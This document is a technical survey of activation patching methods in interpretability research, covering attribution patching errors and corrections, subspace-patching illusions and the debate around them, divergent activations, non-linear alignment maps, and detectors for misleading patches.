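Measuring any of these scores directly requires running each patch, which can take a lot of compute. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each of them at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, and current models are far larger.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. During an ordinary backward pass, software computes the gradient of the metric with respect to each activation, meaning how fast the metric changes as each number in the activation changes. If $a$ is an activation and $m$ is the metric, the estimated effect of patching the clean value into the corrupted run is

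$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

with the gradient taken at the corrupted value. For example, if an activation has two numbers, the patch would change them by 0.5 and −0.2, and the gradients are 3 and 1, the estimate is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3.

Attribution patching needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching in the GPT-2 XL example. He recommends using attribution patching to explore, then checking the most promising components with exact patches.

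The formula treats the model as linear near the corrupted run, so it leaves out interactions between components, which can be large. When Zhang and Nanda patched neighbouring MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' individual effects.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Even for a single component, the gradient estimate may be wrong because it uses only the slope at the starting point. If an attention head's scores for the other tokens stay fixed, the weight it puts on one token follows the same S-shaped curve as the probability formula above. If a patch moves that token's score from −4 to 4, the weight rises by 0.96. But the slope at −4 is only 0.018, so the estimated rise is 8 × 0.018, or 0.14.

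LayerNorm makes attribution patching less accurate for large patches. It rescales the residual stream before each layer, so lengthening the vector without changing its direction has no effect. The gradient along the existing vector is therefore zero, and the estimate leaves out any part of a patch that points that way. This matters little for one head's output but a lot for the whole residual stream. Nanda expected the estimate to be nearly perfect after the last layer, where exact patching always is, but it was poor. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching worked well for head outputs and most layer outputs, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer.

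Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found the same pattern in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The median error was 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the residual stream. For MLP neurons, it was 35.2% when they patched the value before the neuron's nonlinear step and 4.3% when they patched the value after it.

A low median error over all heads is weak reassurance, because most heads have little effect. Zhang and Wang also measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. It was 18.1% in GPT-2 on the IOI task and 60.8% in Gemma-2-9B on factual prompts.

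Attribution patching greatly underestimated the effect of head 4.11, which is part of the published IOI circuit. The head's true effect of 0.765 was the seventh largest in GPT-2, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. A researcher who used exact patches to check only the top 20 estimates would not have tested it. Such a check catches components whose effects the gradient overestimates, but it can miss those it underestimates.

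### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes along the way. With $\delta = a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}$,

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. Software can compute $H\delta$ with one additional backward pass, without ever building $H$. In the attention example, the new term raises the estimate from 0.14 to 0.69, much closer to the true 0.96.

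Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded, whereas earlier corrections had addressed nonlinearity close to the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

When the patch is large, even the corrected formula can overshoot. The remedy is to split the patch into smaller steps and recompute both terms at each one. The table gives the error on the five most important heads.

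| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction works well for IOI with enough steps but barely helps for facts. Another method adds up gradients at ten points along the patch and should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but it still had an error of 63.9% for Pythia-410M. Missing curvature is therefore probably not the main problem on these prompts. One possible cause is the corruption, since Zhang and Wang replaced a word with a random token. When they swapped landmarks instead, the correction removed 54% of the average error in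 GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M, though these figures cover all heads rather than the top five.

The same calculation can also flag estimates that may be unreliable. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate, and treat a ratio above 0.3 as a warning. Head 4.11 had a ratio of 1.32. In a test on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, this method flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The 11% it missed are a greater concern than the false alarms, which only require some extra computation.

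Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily help, because a component's errors tend to have the same sign across prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, correct for these errors by running exact patches on some prompts, working out each component's average error, and adding it to the estimates for other prompts of the same task. In two Qwen models, this cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%, so part of the error evidently repeats across factual prompts, whatever the cause.

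On a single prompt, they look for an error that many components share. They measure a small, varied sample of components exactly, add the sample's median error to the estimates for all unmeasured components, and use the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact patches per layer, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

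If researchers measure a component exactly only on prompts where its estimate is large, its average error on those prompts may not be typical, and adding that average to its estimates on other prompts can make them worse. Zhang, Zheng and Wang therefore leave out this correction when they select measurements this way, and use the uncorrected estimates only to decide which components to patch exactly.

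## When a successful patch gives a false explanation

A patch can change a model's output exactly as the researcher predicted and still support a false account of how the model normally computes that output. Such a result is called an interpretability illusion.

In an illusion, the prompts isolate the right property and patching moves the output the right way, but the model doesn't normally use the patched part to get its answer. This differs from a false negative, in which a component matters but the experiment shows little effect, as when backup heads take over from an ablated name mover head. It also differs from the result of a badly chosen prompt, where the patched components track a property other than the one the researcher meant to study. The best-studied illusions arise when researchers patch only part of an activation.

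### Patching along a direction

One activation can carry several pieces of information, such as a name and its position in the sentence. Many researchers think that each piece corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of all the numbers in the vector, rather than to a few particular numbers. Subspace patching changes an activation along one or more directions and leaves the rest as it was. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

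$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a_{\text{base}})\,v$$

where the base prompt is the one the model is processing and the source prompt supplies the new value. The term in brackets is how far apart the two activations are along $v$.

Nobody can try every direction, so distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training. The researcher picks a place in the model and assembles pairs of prompts, each with a base and a source. Each pair also has a desired answer, which is the one the model should give if one property of the base prompt took its value from the source prompt. The software patches along an arbitrary starting direction, compares the output with the desired answer, and uses gradient descent to adjust the direction until the two match. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher then patches new pairs and reports the interchange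 intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs that give the desired answer.

DAS selects a direction because patching it changes the output, so the changed output is weaker evidence than it would be for an attention head the researcher had picked for some other reason.

### Combining two directions that do nothing

Let $\Delta = a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}}$, and suppose the output responds linearly to the activation, with $w$ giving the response to each number. Patching along $v$ then changes the output by

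$$(v \cdot \Delta)\,(v \cdot w)$$

The first factor is how much the prompts differ along $v$, and the second is how strongly the output responds to $v$. Both have to be nonzero for the patch to work, but they can come from different parts of $v$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this produces an illusion. They combine two perpendicular directions of length 1:

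- A **disconnected direction** $u$ differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model reads it, so $u \cdot w = 0$.
- A **dormant direction** $d$ would affect the output if it changed, but it has the same value on both prompts, so $d \cdot \Delta = 0$.

Patching along either one does nothing. Patching along their combination, $v = (u + d)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the output by

$$\frac{u \cdot \Delta}{\sqrt{2}} \times \frac{d \cdot w}{\sqrt{2}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(u \cdot \Delta)(d \cdot w)$$

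The patch takes a difference along the disconnected direction and adds part of it along the dormant one, which the model would never do itself. Equal parts of $u$ and $d$ give the largest effect, so a training procedure that rewards large effects will tend towards that mixture.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It takes a number $x$, sets three hidden units to $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Here is what happens when we patch from a run with $x' = 3$ into a run with $x = 1$:

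| Patched direction | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ combined | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

For the last row, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two hidden states are $\sqrt{2}$ apart along $v$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$ to the original state. The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as it would if the input were 3. But the third unit, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. Someone who saw only the outputs could not distinguish this patch from the patch on $h_3$.

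### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, when they searched for the direction that carries the position of the repeated name. On the prompt "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from the second name. If the prompt begins "Then, John and Mary" instead, they steer it away from the first. The right answer is "Mary" both times, but copying only this position signal from one run to the other should make the model answer "John".

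They measured the percentage by which a patch lowers the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A value of 0% means no change, and a value above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average after patching. Unlike the recovery formula, this measure still works when both prompts have the same right answer, because it divides by the logit difference of the unpatched run.

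They ran DAS at the last token in two places in layer 8, the hidden neurons of the MLP and the residual stream just after it. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little to the task.

| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its causally relevant part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
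| Its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

The last two rows are possible because an MLP layer discards most of the dimensions of its neurons' activations. This layer has 3,072 neurons, but its output matrix turns their activations into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Any direction is the sum of a part that the matrix removes and a part that it passes on.

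If the MLP direction really represented the name's position, the part that the matrix passes on should differ between the two word orders, and patching that part alone should produce most of the effect. Patching it removed 13.5% of the model's preference for the right name, compared with 46.7% for the full direction, so the full patch relied mostly on differences that the matrix does not pass on to the rest of the model. Patching the whole layer is a second check. Copying everything that these neurons computed on the other prompt slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, whereas copying one direction removed nearly half of it.

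The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Patching only its causally relevant part had an effect of 127.5%, compared with 140.7% for the full direction, and patching the whole activation had a similar effect. The relevant part is less clearly defined here, because every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore counted as relevant the 192 dimensions that the three name mover heads use to compute where to attend. They also calculated, without DAS, the direction that most strongly affects those heads' attention. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, where identical directions score 1 and random ones about 0.03.

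Overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the MLP result, since the test sentences used names, objects and a template that DAS had not seen in training. Searching for 100 directions instead of one increased the effect from 46.7% to 62%.

Makelov and colleagues also tested an MLP layer with random weights. They trained a direction on its neurons and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This patch lowered the logit difference more than the original direction had. The random layer had never learned to track names, so the success of such a patch can depend more on a layer's position in the model than on what the layer computes.

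They therefore expect an illusory direction in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Such a layer receives the components' signal as part of its input, so some combination of its neurons will usually correlate with that signal. Its output matrix can also write in nearly any direction, so some combination of neurons will imitate the signal.

### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

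The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about factual recall. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed ROME, which changes a fact in a language model through a small edit to one MLP layer's output matrix. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that such edits can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the effect almost vanished, with every score below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means that the model assigns the new fact a probability of 1. An edit is supposed to change the model, so it can legitimately use a dormant pathway, but its success does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

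To avoid illusions, Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream and checking its results with other experiments. Everything that earlier components contribute at a token position has to pass through the residual stream there, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP layer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and, as a further safeguard, chooses subspaces that are nearly independent of one another instead of those whose patching has the largest effect.

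### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their main argument uses the three-unit network:

1. According to the check, a direction is illusory if the patch becomes much weaker without the direction's disconnected part.
2. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that $h_3$ is a good direction.
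3. But $h_3$ also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. What remains is (0, 0.4, 0.2).
4. Patching along the remainder keeps only 20% of the effect. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.
5. The check therefore rejects a good explanation.

The fourth step depends on scaling. The remainder has a length of only 0.45, but subspace patching uses directions of length 1. When rescaled to length 1, the remainder keeps 100% of the effect. Rescaling therefore makes $h_3$ look less illusory, and a footnote in the reply is wrong to state that it would make $h_3$ look even more so.

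The check still fails in the toy network, however, because the combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$ also keeps 100% after rescaling. The network's single output responds only to the direction (0, 2, 1), so both remainders point along it, and rescaling makes them the same vector. Without rescaling, the check does even worse, since the illusory direction keeps 40% and the good one 20%. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check fails in this network, but not for the reason they give. In GPT-2, the MLP layer passes on 768 dimensions, so the check can distinguish between directions.

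They also give a more general reason for doubt. Different inputs make a layer's activations vary in many directions, and these need not avoid the directions that the next step ignores. A genuine representation will therefore usually have a disconnected part too. Wu and colleagues agree that cases like the MLP direction will be common, but regard them as facts about the geometry of representations. This is a good objection to treating any disconnected part as suspicious. It is a weaker objection to comparing the patch's effect with and without that part, a test the residual-stream direction passed.

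Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They argue that the percentage change in logit difference can mislead, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the logit difference without changing the answer.

GPT-2 isn't normally that close to indifference on this task. Its average logit difference is about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction is about 1.6 points. Accuracy also misses partial effects, as Wu and colleagues' own results show. When they trained a DAS direction on each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, including 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as sources of the position signal. Judged by accuracy, these two heads would seem to carry less of the signal than the MLP layer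 does, so the low accuracy isn't a good reason to dismiss the result.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. The direction only had to make the model give the other prompt's answer, and many directions could do that without representing anything about landmarks. This weakens the factual recall evidence but not the IOI result, which came from tests on new sentences.

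### What remains in dispute

Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that the distinction between good and illusory directions in the toy network is artificial. It depends on describing the hidden layer by its three units. Rotating the axes gives an equally valid description of the same network:

| New axis | Value on input $x$ | Effect of one unit on the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $0.71x$ | 1.41 | Carries the signal |
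| $(-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$ | $-1.22x$ | 0 | Disconnected |
| $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

The direction that was illusory now carries the whole signal, while $h_3$ is now a mixture of a disconnected axis and a dormant one. The network still computes the same function, so no experiment on its inputs and outputs can distinguish between the two descriptions. Wu and colleagues similarly describe the network as having more than one correct explanation.

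Makelov and colleagues answer that real models have meaningful boundaries between components. Attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work, and a rotation that made the GPT-2 direction look natural would have to mix MLP neurons with other parts of the model. Calling the direction illusory therefore assumes that components are the right units of explanation. Makelov and colleagues have evidence for this assumption, but a patching experiment can't establish it.

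The MLP layer might still take part if it contains two directions that both carry the name's position and cancel each other out. The toy network has such a pair. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the output by 2 and patching along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 2, so patching both units at once would show no effect. Cancellation is conceivable, since some heads in the IOI circuit oppose each other. Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely here because the two contributions would have to cancel almost exactly, and in one MLP layer after another. The experiment with random weights supports them, since it produced the effect without any learned mechanism.

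Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The two sides are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also helped write parts of the original paper and is listed as a co-author of its 2024 conference version.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make part of the dispute measurable. They compare the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. If the model responds roughly linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts of the activation add up to the effect of the whole. Patching one part can then have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect on the output.

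Suppose an activation has two numbers, its values on two prompts differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the output responds to $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes it by 1.207, because this leaves out the perpendicular part of the patch, which would change the output by −0.207. With $w = (0, 1)$, patching the whole activation doesn't change the output, but patching along the halfway direction changes it by 0.5. The second case is the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues, and the first is a milder version with the same geometry.

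The milder version is widespread. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a DAS direction in the final state moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess by changing only the training objective, so that it targeted the effect of the whole patch instead of rewarding larger effects. Much of the effect measured with DAS in such cases therefore comes from its training objective.

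The size of an effect doesn't show which directions are illusory, though. In GPT-2, patching the faithful residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%). In the toy network, patching the illusory direction had exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that when the whole activation doesn't produce an effect, whether that effect is an illusion remains a matter of interpretation.

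The practical risk is the same under either label. Suppose an auditor trains a direction in an MLP layer, and patching it stops a model from recommending one company. If patching the whole layer doesn't stop the recommendations, the preference may come from elsewhere in the model, and retraining that layer may not remove it.

### Activations the model never produces

In the toy network, the illusion can't be identified by checking whether the patched state is off-distribution. The illusory patch produces (2, 1, 1), which is off-distribution because $h_2$ is always 0 on real inputs, but the good patch produces (1, 0, 3), which is also off-distribution because $h_1$ and $h_3$ are always equal in normal runs.

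Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that patching part of an activation almost inevitably has this result. Suppose a model's activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius $r$. Take one activation at the far right, $(r, 0)$, and another at the top, $(0, r)$. Patching the first coordinate of one into the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

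$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} > r$$

The patched activation is outside the circle, although both originals were on it. With enough pairs of prompts, the same thing happens for every shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also found patched activations like this in practice, including with a version of DAS and with patches that add the average difference between two classes.

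They distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation, as with the mismatch between $h_1$ and $h_3$ in the good patch. Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs.

Their example of a hidden pathway is a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active, and otherwise to class B. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. On natural inputs from class A, only the first or second unit is ever active. Grant and colleagues then took the average difference between the classes and added it to two activations from class B:

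| Activation | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Patched B, first example | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Patched B, second example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches succeed. The first works through a unit that no natural input activates, but the second works through a unit that the network normally uses for class A. Averaging the two would hide this difference.

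A patch that activates a hidden pathway can also work on the tested prompts and fail on others. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and an extra number that represents the context. The network assigns the first patched example to A when that number is below 0.75, but to C when it is 0.9. Every natural input at 0.9 still belongs to A or B. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would report that the patch succeeded. Testing every context is infeasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far patched activations diverge from natural ones and test whether the results depend on context.

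Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. The toy network's state (2, 1, 1) differs from the natural state (3, 0, 3) by (−1, 1, −2), but both produce the same output. By Grant and colleagues' definition, this divergence is therefore harmless to a claim about what the network outputs. However, it invalidates any claim about which unit carried the signal.

They have no general method for deciding which divergences are harmful. As a partial remedy, they add a term to the DAS training objective. This term pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on the term reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a modified form of the term alone cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions also worked better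 on classes left out of training. Less divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Alignment maps that can fit any network

DAS rotates an activation and treats some of the rotated numbers as a variable in an algorithm, such as "the repeated name comes first". An alignment map is the function that translates between activations and variables. A rotation is a linear map, but the underlying theory, causal abstraction, also allows nonlinear maps, including far more complicated ones. These could capture information that no single direction does.

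Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without restrictions on the map, the method can match any network to any algorithm for the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
3. At every layer, some activation exists for each possible output.
4. The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
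5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If a layer gives each input a different activation, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activation. It can then compute the algorithm's answer and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the network only has to pass on what the map has computed.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on the IOI task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the repeated name came first or second. With a non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. So even the fifth assumption wasn't needed in practice.

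Linear maps were much better evidence. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose during training along with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. This suggests allowing only linear maps, but then a researcher would miss anything the model represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, since nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

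Considering only linear representations may miss little in language models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do use such representations. But researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, so the lack of known examples is limited evidence that none exist.

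Using only linear maps doesn't make a successful patch trustworthy either. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests the maps can learn part of the task themselves. Testing on new data exposes some of these failures. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the non-linear map scored poorly on the IOI task. But the illusory MLP direction in GPT-2 was linear, and it still had its effect on names and sentences absent from its training data.

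## Whether software can detect a misleading patch

An illusory patch produces the expected output, so an automatic check has to examine something else, most obviously the patched activation. Software can record the activations a model produces on ordinary prompts, measure how far the patched one is from them, and warn the user if the distance is large.

### The distance check in reward-lens

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a library with such a check. The library is for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, but the same check would apply to any transformer. The user first runs the model on ordinary inputs, and the software stores the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each component's activations. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of each patched activation $a$ from the mean:

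$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

This distance accounts for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. If an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 1, a shift of 10 in the first or 1 in the second gives a distance of 1.

By default, the software flags a patch if *D* is above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if the patch changes the gap in reward between two responses by less than 10%, and pernicious otherwise. Both terms come from Grant and colleagues. The software also reports the share of components whose patches were not pernicious, and warns the user if this share is below 0.7. Nadaf advises users to consult the check when they use zero ablation, since a vector of zeros is off-distribution by construction.

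A threshold of 2 makes sense for a single number, because about 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of the mean. But the Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction to a variance of 1, so the average squared distance of natural activations equals the number of dimensions, which is 4,096 in the models that Nadaf tested. The last column below assumes a normal distribution.

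| Dimensions | Typical distance of a natural activation | Natural activations within a distance of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5% |
| 200 | 14 | Practically none |
| 4,096 | 64 | Practically none |

As Nadaf describes it, the check would therefore flag nearly every activation, patched or not. Only the 10% rule would distinguish between patches, and it would label every patch with a substantial effect pernicious, even though those are the patches a researcher is looking for. In a sweep over the 64 attention and MLP layers of one of these models, 20 components with effects of at least 10% would trigger the reliability warning.

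A better threshold is easy to find. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, which applies the same distance to reactor measurements, uses a percentile of the distances in the training data. Estimating the covariance matrix is harder. The reactor study had 302 samples for 96 features and had to adjust the matrix to make it usable. With 4,096 dimensions, the matrix can't even be inverted unless the user has more than 4,096 natural activations or makes a similar adjustment.

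The 10% rule has a more basic problem. In the three-unit network from the last section, the good patch changed the output fully but produced the state (1, 0, 3), which is off-distribution. The rule would therefore label it pernicious, just like the illusory patch.

Nadaf calls the check "a partial mitigation, not a solution" and reports no experiment on whether the check's labels are correct. Such an experiment would need patches whose correct labels are already known.

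### Adding pathways to know the right answer

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such patches by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway consists of 24 units. A unit reads the input $x$ of a later MLP layer at the last token and outputs

$$\max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

where $u$ is a direction and $b$ is slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on all these prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. But a patch can push $u \cdot x$ above $b$. Suppose the highest natural value is 4.0, the standard deviation is 1 and $b$ is 4.3. A patch that raises $u \cdot x$ to 5.3 makes the unit output 1.0, which at the strength Liu and Chen chose moves the logit difference by about 3.

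For half of the units, $u$ is a direction in which natural activations vary a lot, so a patch can trigger these units by going too far along it. For the other half, $u$ is a direction in which natural activations hardly vary, much like the dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

Liu and Chen tested whether a successful patch relied on the pathway by switching the pathway off and repeating the patch. If the model no longer gave the desired answer, they counted the patch as a wrong-mechanism success.

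The experiments used two tasks. In one, the model chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". In the other, it chooses a singular or plural verb after a phrase like "The keys near the cabinet". The experiments included 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, which varied the model, task, patch location, type of pathway and random seed. Some interventions were full patches, some used DAS, and others added the average difference between two classes of prompts.

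Three of the four types of pathway are visible in individual units, because one uses new units that are normally silent, another drives an existing neuron out of its usual range, and the third spreads the extra input over 64 neurons. The fourth, which Liu and Chen call in-range, spreads the input over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

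### How well distance works

Liu and Chen scored each detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. For example, if two wrong-mechanism successes score 5 and 2 and two genuine ones score 4 and 1, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain a poor result.

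One detector measured a patch's distance to the nearest natural activation. Another measured its distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest ones (local PCA). On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and type of pathway, so patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. On verb agreement, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62.

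Liu and Chen suggest that an added pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Reversing the ranking wouldn't help, because some scores were above 0.5 and a user with a real model couldn't tell whether to reverse it.

Local-PCA distance looks better when unsuccessful patches are included, scoring 0.65 to 0.84 at finding interventions in which a visible pathway supplied more than half of the logit difference. A developer who validated a distance check on all patches might therefore consider it useful, although users need it mainly for the successful ones.

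The Mahalanobis distance scored higher than the other two everywhere except on verb agreement in the Pythia models, but its scores still varied widely:

| Model | Gender, visible pathways | Gender, in-range | Verbs, visible pathways | Verbs, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.65–0.73 | 0.60 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.66–0.69 | 0.44 | 0.46–0.50 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.60–0.61 | 0.40 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.50 |
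| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32–0.38 | 0.50 | 0.28–0.32 | 0.30 |

This differs somewhat from the check in reward-lens. Liu and Chen reduced the activations to 200 dimensions, added a term for whatever lay outside them, and used the distance only to rank patches. They also patched the residual stream of language models, whereas reward-lens patches the attention and MLP outputs of reward models. So their results test the idea behind Nadaf's check rather than the check itself. Still, the idea worked fairly well on GPT-2 and did worse than guessing on Qwen2.5-7B, so validating it on the first model would have misled someone who then used it on the second.

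Grant and colleagues proposed a more elaborate procedure, which adds the unnatural part of a patched activation to ordinary activations and measures how much the output changes. In Liu and Chen's tests, the procedure's scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

### Testing what happens after the patch

Liu and Chen's own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), tests whether the answer depends on unusual activity later in the model. It has four steps:

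1. Run the model on ordinary prompts. For each of the two answers, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Apply the patch and note the model's answer and the logit difference $d$.
3. Repeat the patched run, but force each of these neurons to stay within its range for that answer. The software does this layer by layer, so later layers respond to the corrected values of earlier ones. Call the new logit difference $d_{\text{clamped}}$.
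4. Divide the part of the logit difference that disappeared by the typical logit difference on ordinary prompts:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; s\,(d - d_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median } |d_{\text{natural}}|}$$

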